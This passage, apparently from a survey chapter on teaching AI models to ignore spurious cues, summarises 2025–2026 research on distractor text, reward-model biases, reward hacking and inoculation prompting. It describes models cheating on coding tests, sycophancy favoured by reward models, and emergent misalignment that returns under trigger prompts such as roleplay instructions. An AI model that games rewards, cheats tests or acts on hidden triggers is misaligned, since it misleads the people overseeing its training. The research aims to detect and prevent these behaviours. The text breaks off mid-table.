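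### Rewarding a model for finding the right source

Lee and colleagues tried several ways to make models ignore the noise. Better instructions helped little, and fine-tuning on worked examples usually made things worse. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers did better, but a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model used the right information or already knew the answer.

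They therefore added a second reward, RARE. While reasoning, the model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful information between two markers. A second model compares this passage with a known reference and gives the reward if the two match. The table shows average scores in the noisy conditions.

| Model | Noise | Before training | Reward for the answer | Reward for answer and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
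| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 35.7 | 38.1 | 44.6 |
| | Unrelated chat | 34.8 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| | Misleading text | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random documents | 45.5 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| | Unrelated chat | 49.4 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| | Misleading text | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

(The paper prints 55.5 instead of 44.6, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores it lists is 44.6.) The second reward helped in every row, though mostly by only a point or two. Training with RARE also improved scores on questions without noise, so the models had not just learned to ignore their context. The method needs training questions for which the helpful information is already known. The researchers had another AI model write this information as hints.

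Fine-tuning on examples can work in other settings. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), irrelevant documents lowered a language model's scores on factual questions by 30–40%, and training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%.

### Tests of newer models

The models in these two studies date from 2025. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, by putting about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before each question. Average accuracy changed little, and for GPT-5.5 it changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on each of four benchmarks.

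The averages hide changes on single questions. Suppose the added words raise a model's success rate on one question from 50% to 80% and lower it on another from 80% to 50%. The average stays the same, although each question has changed by 30 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured the average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, and the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. These are their results on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, in percentage points and corrected for chance variation between attempts:

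| Model | Change in average accuracy | Average size of change per question | Loss on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The affected questions differed from model to model, so nobody could identify them from the questions alone. The models in the table answered without reasoning. A little reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more stable. This seems to contradict the counting experiment, but unlike a statement about probabilities, made-up words contain nothing to reason about. More reasoning did not keep helping. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's calculation errors largely disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem.

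Language models still struggle to ignore irrelevant text that looks as if it belongs. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as translating a document that contained three stray notes, for example a leftover remark about the output format. A model passed if it did the task and followed none of the notes. No model was fully reliable, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Among Qwen3 models run without reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest to 37.6% for the largest.

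This failure falls between distraction and a wrong goal. A model that obeys a stray note is competently following an instruction, but the instruction isn't the user's. Su and colleagues think that larger models read too much into the text. As evidence, they measured how improbable failed responses were under each model, relative to correct ones. The ratio was 2.24 for the smallest model and 1.30 for one with 32 billion parameters. However, all the failed responses came from the largest Qwen3 model, whose style may simply be more probable under the bigger models.

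Reasoning made the smaller Qwen3 models worse at ignoring the notes, but it helped the three that use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network handles each token. Other 2026 results are also mixed. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested models on four-step logic problems that included irrelevant rules. Two small models, phi-4-reasoning-plus and qwen3.5-9b, made no errors even with 128 such rules, while a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) tested models on pictures and found that reasoning models mentioned irrelevant objects more often than the models they were built from. GPT-5 mentioned such objects much more often in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

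The best models tested in 2026 cope well, on average, with plainly meaningless text. Models seem to cope less well with text that resembles part of the task, and neither larger size nor reasoning reliably solves that problem.

### The cost of filtering too hard

A model that ignored everything except the question would never be distracted, but it also couldn't use a document. Lee and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in automatic methods that rewrite a model's instructions or keep notes for it. These methods removed only some of the noise and sometimes discarded information the task required.

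In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the tradeoff inside five small language models. In their running example, a model completes a sentence about the capital of Germany. Adding "Computers are useful" before the sentence lowers the model's score for "Berlin", while adding a sentence that states the answer raises it. The researchers first took the output of all the middle-layer attention heads from a run without the added sentence and substituted it into the run with that sentence, at the point where the model predicts the next word. This restored 41–90% of the score lost to irrelevant text, but it also removed 45–87% of the gain from helpful text, because the substituted output came from a run without the helpful text.

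A narrower filter did better. It targeted attention heads that took in irrelevant text while contributing less to the right answer, but not those that retrieve useful information. It blocked about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the added text. This recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on four other tasks and kept most of the benefit of helpful text. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the approach may not work as well in current ones.

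Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-8B to ignore stray notes. When the task was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, its pass rate rose from 60.0% to 75.5% after training. Its scores also rose slightly on two standard instruction-following tests, which check whether a model follows explicit requests from the user. Those tests don't measure whether the trained model would still act on notes in a document when the user wants it to, such as an editor's comments on a draft.

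## Reward models built to ignore length and style

The last section covered language models rewarded for answers that researchers could check against a known answer or source. There is no answer key for whether a reply is helpful or polite, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people prefer. They then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

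A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward r. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with each pair labeled to show which answer a rater preferred. Training makes these labels as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that Brown and Young fitted to their agents' choices. As before, an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred under this formula.

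A preference label records which answer the rater chose, but not why. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer, use more bullet points or agree with the user, the reward model can fit the labels partly by giving higher scores to answers with those features.

In the next stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty of strength c for drifting away from the starting model. The ideal result is then

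new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/c)

Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the reward model gives the longer one 0.5 points more, which corresponds to a preference of only 62% to 38%. Optimization with c = 0.5 makes the longer answer 2.7 times as likely as the shorter one, and c = 0.1 makes it 148 times as likely, so a slight bias in the reward model can become a strong bias in the language model. Researchers call it reward hacking when a language model earns higher rewards in this way without serving people better. The reward itself is wrong here, unlike in CoinRun, where the agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

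### Which cues reward models use

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested one older reward model and four newer ones that were at or near the top of a leaderboard. The models scored wrong answers to school arithmetic questions against short right answers, averaging 171 words, and long ones, averaging 477. The older model did no better than chance at ranking the short right answers above wrong ones, but it often ranked the long ones above them. Several newer models were more likely to rank a wrong answer above a right one when the right one was long. Their developers had chosen training data to discourage a preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

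All five models also favoured answers that agreed with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model otherwise judged correctly, the model preferred that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Starting a right answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

### Compressing the answer

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to filter out such cues without listing them. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short list of numbers and computes the reward from that list alone. This is an information bottleneck. If X is the pair of answers, S the compressed version and Y the rater's choice, training looks for the largest

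I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

The first term is the information S contains about the choice. The second is any other information S retains about the answers once the choice is known, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes it.

InfoRM approximates both terms because neither can be calculated directly. The network gives each number in the list a mean and a spread, then draws the number at random. The first term becomes the usual Bradley–Terry fit, based on these random draws. The second becomes a penalty for departing from a standard bell curve. A number that always follows that curve is pure noise and adds no penalty. The network is penalized when it carries information by varying a number's mean from answer to answer.

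The researchers built InfoRM on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. They compared it with a standard reward model, both with and without the drift penalty, and with several methods that combine reward models. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, InfoRM beat the standard model by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points. On RM-Bench, which controls for style, the gain was only 0.4 to 1.2 points.

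GPT-4 then judged answers from the trained language models. With Llama2-7B and helpfulness prompts, InfoRM's answers won 58.5% of comparisons with the standard model's and lost 13.9%. They were also substantially shorter. But with Qwen2.5-7B and harmlessness prompts, InfoRM's answers won only 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% against those of a standard model with the drift penalty.

### Outliers as a warning sign

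Miao and colleagues also use the compressed space to detect reward hacking. They record where the language model's answers lie before reinforcement learning, then measure how far later answers are from that cloud. They use the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here s is the new answer's list of numbers, μ is the average list before training, and Σ describes how the numbers normally vary together. A shift of 5 counts as a distance of 5 in a number that normally varies by about 1, but only 1 in a number that normally varies by about 5.

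If the original answers follow a bell curve, the squared distance has a known distribution (chi-squared). The researchers flag an answer if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time. The share of flagged answers stayed low early in training and rose sharply when reward hacking began, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. The distance can also serve as a penalty on the reward. With this penalty, InfoRM won more often than it lost in the Qwen comparison above.

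To check the method, the researchers had GPT-4 identify hacked answers using a list of common signs, such as excessive caution and repetition. Those answers were consistently far from the original cloud in InfoRM's compressed space. In a standard reward model's internal space, outliers did not reliably indicate hacking. The check is useful evidence, but it compares one automatic detector with another. Distance also only measures how unfamiliar an answer is, so it could flag an unusually good answer and miss a flaw that the language model had from the start.

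### Splitting the representation in two

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, extend InfoRM by giving the unwanted information somewhere to go. Their CausalRM turns each answer into a "causal" list of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" list of 512. Training combines four pressures:

1. The reward depends only on the causal list, which has to predict the raters' choices.
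2. Both lists pay a compression penalty like InfoRM's.
3. The two lists together must allow the network to reconstruct its original representation of the answer, so that information doesn't simply disappear.
4. A small adversary tries to predict the raters' choices from the non-causal list, and training changes that list to make the adversary fail.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-Math-7B for mathematics and Qwen2.5-7B for dialogue. They compared CausalRM with a standard reward model, with InfoRM, and with GoalRM, which trains the representation to separate good answers from bad ones. On new kinds of mathematics problems, CausalRM picked the better answer 85.6% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the standard model. On new dialogue data, the scores were 62.3% and 59.7%.

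They also planted a cue in the dialogue data by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test, they added the phrase to 30% of all answers regardless of quality. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost compared with a version trained on clean data, along with results on the two main mathematics tests.

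| Reward model | Its accuracy, mathematics | Language model's accuracy after RLHF, mathematics | Points lost to the planted phrase, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 11.4 |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 8.9 |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 4.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 1.7 |

Before RLHF, the language model's accuracy was 66.9%, so training with InfoRM lowered it substantially. Yang and colleagues found that the model had started to cut its solutions short and leave out the box that should contain the final answer. The scoring program often had no answer to read, so part of the drop came from formatting errors. Miao's team had tested InfoRM on dialogue and summaries.

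The planted phrase is a weak stand-in for flattery because it doesn't praise the user or agree with anything, but it clearly tests what happens when a cue stops working. A model that chose the answer with the phrase whenever only one answer had it, and was otherwise unaffected, would lose about 9 points. The standard model lost more, perhaps because the phrase also kept it from learning better features.

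### Recovering the prompt from the answer

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), Lu, Yang and colleagues strengthen a wanted cue instead of suppressing unwanted ones. They assume that a good answer contains enough information to work out what the user asked. Their method, CARP, trains a simple decoder to predict a numerical summary of the prompt from a summary of the answer. The decoder learns from 20,000 prompts with four answers each. Answers to the same prompt share its subject but differ in style, so style does little to help the decoder.

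The decoder's squared error, s, is lower when an answer reflects the prompt better. CARP adds k × s to each answer's reward while fitting the labels. The sum has to do the job that the reward would normally do alone, so the reward that remains is

new reward = ordinary reward − k × s

With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, CARP raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. RRM, which adds artificial training pairs to counter spurious cues, scored 85.9%. With the 2B model, CARP raised accuracy from 72.5% to 74.5%, but RRM reached 75.5%. Lu and colleagues report results for the best-performing value of k, which may make CARP's gains look somewhat larger than they are.

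The decoder scored the original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It scored the answer that raters had preferred above the one they had rejected 48.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the score adds something that human labels lack. The result also means that the score can't replace those labels. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a factually wrong answer can score well if it stays on topic.

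Refusals are another problem, since a good refusal of a harmful request may look off-topic. CARP therefore switches off the extra term when that term strongly contradicts the label. Even so, accuracy on the safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2% with the 9B model and from 83.2% to 79.1% with the 2B model.

### When raters reward the cue

InfoRM's objective favours cues that predict the raters' choices, for whatever reason. Suppose that a cue always favours one of the two answers, and that the compressed version must either keep the whole cue or drop it. Considered on its own, the cue is worth keeping if the information it gives about the choice exceeds β times the other information it carries.

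| How often the cue favours the preferred answer | Information about the choice (bits) | Other information (bits) | Worth keeping if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | never |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

A bottleneck therefore removes weak cues, which may not be the spurious ones. If length favours the preferred answer 70% of the time and factual accuracy only 60% of the time, a β of 0.1 keeps length and drops accuracy.

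The results with the planted phrase only partly support this argument. The phrase was a strong cue, and it reduced InfoRM's accuracy, but far less than it reduced the standard model's. The calculation doesn't explain why compression helped that much.

CausalRM has the same limitation in principle. Its adversary removes anything that predicts the raters' choices from the non-causal list, including spurious cues, while fitting the preference data favors keeping those cues in the causal list. Yang and colleagues argue that the split still makes it easier to keep such cues away from the reward. Their results support this, since the full version scored 70.6% on the planted-phrase test, compared with 66.8% for a version without the split. They also prove that the method can recover the causal information under certain conditions, but acknowledge that finding true causes from preference data alone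 remains an open problem in general.

Raters do reward some of these cues. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model that adds up weighted scores for named behaviours, using labels from a Gemma language model that judged answers by the written principles for Anthropic's Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users too readily, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Because sycophancy had its own weight, the researchers could follow the principles rather than the labels and replace that weight with a penalty. This substantially reduced the effect of users' stated opinions on the reward model's ratings.

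### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Developers can also put this kind of knowledge into the training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs of answers that differ in one quality that should matter, and pairs labeled "tie" that differ only in something like bullet points. One way to train on a tie is to count each answer as the winner half the time. The Bradley–Terry loss is then 0.69 if the two rewards are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2 points, so training pushes the rewards together. Ordinary labels can't train the model to ignore bullet points if the better answers nearly always have them.

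Changing one attribute without changing others is difficult, however. *DynaCF* (2026) uses fixed rules to change surface cues, and checks that mathematics and code answers keep their numbers and other key elements. Lu and colleagues tested length by having a language model lengthen an answer and then shorten the result. Both versions had been rewritten, so a reward model's reaction to rewritten text was less likely to affect the comparison. The standard 9B reward model chose the longer version 24.6% of the time, and CARP chose it 48.0% of the time. Given one long answer that stayed on topic and another that drifted, CARP chose the first 64.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the standard model.

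Raters can supply the missing knowledge by explaining their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses such explanations to train reward models for robot tasks. Since explanations are expensive to collect, the paper also tests the method with explanations for only a quarter or half of the preference pairs.

### When ignoring length does harm

Miao and colleagues argue that the amount of detail can matter to people but sheer length does not. The distinction is sensible, but detail and length usually go together, and the labels don't separate them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and listed five in which the true reward fell in at least one setting. One of the five is work by Bu and others on separating length from quality.

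CausalRM's average reward barely changed with length on the mathematics tests. Its standard deviation across groups of answers of different lengths was 0.03, compared with 0.14 for a version equivalent to InfoRM. Ignoring length can be a fault if the longer answers are better. To show that CausalRM still responds to correctness, Yang and colleagues changed the final answer in mathematics solutions. This changed CausalRM's rewards more, and more consistently, than those of the other models. The test is convincing for mathematics, where one number decides whether a solution is right, but it doesn't measure whether CausalRM rewards the amount of detail a person wants in an explanation.

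Fein and colleagues tried a more direct method of removing length. They took the average internal representation of long correct answers, subtracted that of short correct answers, and removed the resulting direction from the reward model. This reduced the length bias in both the older model and the newer ones that had overcorrected, and average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same approach failed to correct the models' bias toward agreeing with users. Making the models less likely to endorse a user's wrong answer also made them less likely to endorse a correct one, or caused other problems.

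Removing one cue can also increase reliance on another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward that subtracted points for length. With the strongest penalty, average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The researchers argue that this happened because a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt, and reward models already give higher scores to confident answers.

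They also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction worked, shifted the bias elsewhere or removed something useful. The same corrected reward model can have any of these effects, depending on which language model developers train with it. In Yang's mathematics experiment, InfoRM's accuracy was 1.8 points below the standard reward model's, but the language model trained with InfoRM scored 19.8 points lower than the one trained with the standard model. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two different starting models and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 works in their survey reported enough evidence that a correction had removed a bias without creating another.

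## Fine-tuning a language model to learn one trait and not another

A reward model can learn to reward length or flattery because its training data don't separate them from quality. Fine-tuning, which continues a language model's training on examples of a wanted behaviour, has a similar problem. If the examples also share an unwanted trait, the model tends to learn both. For instance, the examples might be code files that are well documented but contain security holes. When a model learns only the wanted trait from such data and shows it in new situations, researchers call this selective generalization.

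Developers can filter out the bad examples, but little remains if nearly every example shows both traits. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, proposed a method that keeps all the examples:

1. Write an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish."
2. Add it to the training examples as a system prompt, leaving the questions and answers unchanged.
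3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

In one test, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on arithmetic problems with answers written in Spanish, in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model later answered in English capitals 1–2% of the time. When the training prompts included an instruction to answer in Spanish, the rate was 35% under a standard system prompt and 75% when that prompt also asked the model to be concise. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, 96–100% of the answers were in Spanish without capitals. The training data contained no answers in English capitals or in Spanish without capitals.

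### Emergent misalignment

The method's main use so far is against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code have also praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples. The resulting models rarely gave misaligned answers to general questions, although they still wrote insecure code.

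Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, measured the effect on models trained to give harmful advice. They asked each model 48 general questions and counted the harmful answers among the coherent ones.

| Harmful advice in training | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 3.3% | 81.0% | 28.4% |
| Extreme sports | 7.1% | 40.9% | 17.2% |

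(After ordinary fine-tuning on financial advice, only about 440 of every 1,200 answers were coherent enough to count.)

The financial advice itself stayed reckless. Its harm score fell only from 94.5 to 84.2 out of 100, even though the training instruction was to give exactly this kind of advice. Inoculation worked much better on style. When the wanted trait was writing in French and the unwanted one was writing in capital letters, it lowered the score for capitals from 90.5 to 9.1 and raised the score for French from 27.5 to 53.3.

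### Why asking for a trait can weaken the lesson

Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training pushes the model less to change in general. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of starting its answer in Spanish, and the prompt raises this to 95%. The push towards Spanish, which is 1 − p as in the small transformers, then falls from 0.98 to 0.05. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so the push towards them stays high.

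To test this explanation, the researchers first taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an inoculation prompt that asked for Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than a direct request for capitals. The results therefore only partly support the explanation.

If the explanation is right, a prompt must produce the unwanted trait to suppress it. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code prevented emergent misalignment, while a nearly identical one that didn't mention them did not. The poor result for financial advice also fits this prediction. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried the same instruction on the same kind of model and found that instructions of this sort often failed to produce harmful advice, possibly because the models refused.

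However, choosing the wording of the instruction can be difficult. "You are malicious" nearly eliminated emergent misalignment from insecure code, but "You are evil" reduced it much less. In another experiment, a model picked up a preference for owls from lists of numbers written by a model with that preference. An instruction to hate owls prevented this, while an instruction to love birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the word "owl" mattered more than the attitude the instruction expressed.

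Inoculation can also suppress the wanted trait. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it learn capitals less well. In one of Dymkiewicz and colleagues' tests, the model was supposed to learn to state its confidence without learning a poetic style. Inoculation lowered the poetry score from 71.6 to 20.2, but it also lowered the confidence score from 85.2 to 71.3.

### Traits that return under a trigger

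Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The model said it was Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the format of those 90 examples. The researchers then trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", a method called inoculation. Seven of them gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of answers when tested without the instruction. When the instruction was included in the test, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models for which inoculation had worked, far above the rate without inoculation.

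Other prompts also brought the trait back. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" sometimes triggered it, even though it is an instruction to do the opposite. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but made others answer as Hitler up to 90% of the time. A second inoculation prompt worked better, and the trait returned only under prompts very close to the original.

The models trained on insecure code had similar triggers. Those inoculated with the "malicious, evil" instruction gave misaligned answers when prompted with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code, so the prompt alone can't explain the answers. Testing only with the standard system prompt would miss this problem.

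### Adding a few clean examples

In ordinary inoculation, the model never sees how to behave when nobody asks for the unwanted trait. Dymkiewicz and colleagues therefore use a small set of clean examples, which show only the wanted trait. These are 5% of the available data, but the researchers repeat them until they make up a quarter of the training examples. The clean examples have varied system prompts, including irrelevant statements and explicit rejections of the inoculation prompt. The other examples keep the inoculation prompt.

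The table compares this method, stratified inoculation, with two others that used the same 5% of clean examples but didn't repeat them. Scores run from 0 to 100 and come from tests with a standard system prompt.

| Wanted / unwanted trait | Unwanted: ordinary | Unwanted: inoculated | Unwanted: stratified | Wanted: ordinary | Wanted: inoculated | Wanted: stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French / capitals | 83.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 32.0 | 52.9 | 71.2 |
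| Introducing itself / sycophancy | 69.2 | 47.1 | 22.9 | 99.5 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| Stating confidence / poetic style | 67.4 | 16.4 | 11.4 | 83.4 | 67.9 | 81.0 |
| Historical context / extreme-sports harm | 81.8 | 58.3 | 22.5 | 84.1 | 76.7 | 83.0 |
| Technical terms / financial harm | 89.9 | 76.7 | 17.4 | 89.6 | 87.9 | 80.1 |
| Advice for different cases / medical harm | 94.7 | 73.3 | 22.9 | 84.7 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

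The researchers also tried six kinds of prompt that did not ask for the unwanted trait. Under these prompts, the average score for capitals was 31.1 with ordinary inoculation and 5.2 with the stratified version. The average score for financial harm fell from 79.1 to 28.6, still far above the 3.9 of a model trained only on clean examples.

The method depends on sorting the examples correctly. If mixed examples get into the clean set, the unwanted trait appears much more often, but giving the inoculation prompt to clean examples does little harm. Developers should therefore leave doubtful examples out of the clean set.

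Discarding the mixed data was a strong alternative. When the researchers trained models on only the clean 5%, repeated about 20 times, the models kept 91% of the wanted trait, compared with 97% for stratified inoculation, where 100% is the result of training on a full set of clean examples. The unwanted trait appeared less often under the six kinds of prompt. But the repetition damaged some models, and many of the financial model's answers were too garbled to score.

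### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model. This takes three steps:

1. Train one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach it to the model and freeze it, then train a second adapter on the mixed data.
3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

The frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait, so training pushes the second adapter less to learn it. A gated version lets training adjust how strongly the frozen adapter acts. A complementary-gated version also weakens the second adapter wherever it strengthens the frozen one.

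The researchers compared these with ordinary inoculation and three other methods. Preventative steering shifts the model's internal activity towards the unwanted trait during training, then removes the shift. Concept ablation removes the internal directions linked to the trait while the model trains. KL regularization penalises the model for changing its answers on unrelated text. These are the average results over nine pairs of traits and five model families:

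| Method | Suppression of the unwanted trait | Wanted trait kept |
|---|---|---|
| Basic adapter | Strongest | Less than with inoculation prompting |
| Gated adapter | Stronger than preventative steering | Similar to preventative steering |
| Complementary-gated adapter | Similar to preventative steering | Similar to ordinary fine-tuning |
| Inoculation prompting | Weaker than preventative steering | Similar to ordinary fine-tuning |

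Concept ablation and KL regularization gave worse tradeoffs overall than the adapters. The results varied a lot between pairs of traits, so the size of the adapters' advantage is uncertain. The comparison favoured the rival methods in one respect, because the researchers often picked the best of several versions of each but used the first adapter they trained.

Adapters have a clearer advantage over inoculation prompting when no prompt can produce the unwanted trait. In one test, the training answers were in French, but a cipher shifted the first letter of each word by 7 places in the alphabet, the second by 8, and so on, so "bon" became "iww". The model couldn't write this cipher when asked, and inoculation prompting didn't stop it from learning the cipher. With any of the three adapter versions, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it never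 saw an ordinary French word in training.

A frozen adapter with random weights didn't help. One trained on an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and unwanted traits, so part of the effect may come from training the model in a condition that is absent later.

Riché and colleagues looked for unexpected triggers in three of the setups, using prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. Inoculation prompting left many strong triggers. The basic adapter added none that they could find, and the gated version added a few weak ones in one setup. The complementary-gated version had clear triggers in two setups, but they were much weaker than those from inoculation prompting. An automated auditor that held 20 conversations with each model found no new triggers for the basic and gated adapters. The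 researchers consider this weak evidence that none exist.

### Results from reinforcement learning

The experiments so far trained models on fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, models produce their own answers and may discover how to reward hack, for example by writing a program that exits before the tests can fail. According to Dubiński and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in the company's production training. The Anthropic researchers tested the models without the inoculation instruction.

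In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the benefit with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave the model hints about how to cheat. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in other situations. Models whose training prompt said that reward hacking was acceptable also learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that hadn't. Jose and Stastny mention another replication by Golechha and others that found no measurable benefit.

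Researchers also tried to inoculate a model before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 of models without inoculation. A model's stated approval of a behaviour therefore doesn't show that learning the behaviour will be harmless.

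Whether a model cheats can also depend on the prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated in nearly every attempt with the training prompt but almost never without it.

Dubiński and colleagues tested two features of reinforcement learning that might weaken triggers. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's lowered misalignment under the exact inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6% and removed it under harmless and opposite prompts. The same change didn't help Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same answers with the reasoning removed still lowered the rate to 6.3%, so the reasoning text explains only a small part of the drop.

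### Not learned, or learned for certain prompts?

After inoculation prompting, a model has often learned both the unwanted trait and when to show it. In the Hitler experiment, the clearest case, the right prompt produced the trait more often than training without inoculation did. Dymkiewicz and colleagues could even choose the trigger by adding a password to the inoculation prompt in training. The trained models showed the unwanted trait far more with the right password than with a wrong one or none.

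A model that shows a trait on request hasn't necessarily kept it from the training data, because the original model might have complied too. Riché and colleagues therefore define a trigger's strength by comparing the two models:

strength = (trained model's rate with the prompt − its rate with a neutral prompt) − (the same difference for the original model)

If a prompt raises the rate from 5% to 40% in the trained model and from 5% to 10% in the original, its strength is 30 percentage points.

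For the basic adapter, the evidence points more towards the model not having learned the trait, since the tests found no new triggers and the adapter that supplied the trait is gone. But the tests covered a limited set of prompts, so an untried trigger could still exist. The cipher would be a stricter test. The original model couldn't write it even when asked, so any prompt that made the trained model write it would show that the model had learned something in training. Riché and colleagues did not include the cipher in their search for triggers.

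## How to tell useful filtering from reliance on a spurious cue

Ordinary tests can miss a trait that returns under a particular prompt, and they can just as easily miss what a system ignores. Whether a system is right to ignore a cue depends on whether the cue still predicts the right answer in use, and whether there are enough data to learn how to use it. The table compares one example from each of the nine cases:

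| Example | What it ignored | Who or what chose this | Reason | Did the ignored cue still predict the right answer in use? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best, 20 data sets | Cues after the first that separates the options | The rule's designers | Scarce data | Yes | 71% right, against 68% for regression |
| Last week's flu figure | All searches and older figures | Forecasters | Unstable cue | Yes, but the relation had changed | Average error 0.20 points, against 0.38 for Google |
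| Pong policy with a mask | The previous action | A search over masks | Unstable cue | No | Score 11.6, against −4.0 without a mask |
| Causal features, 16 tasks | Features that are not causes | Researchers | Fear of unstable cues | Mostly | No gain in any task, and often a clear loss |
| One-layer, one-head parity networks | Four of the five numbers | Training | None; the shortcut was easier | Yes | No run in 30 learned the true rule |
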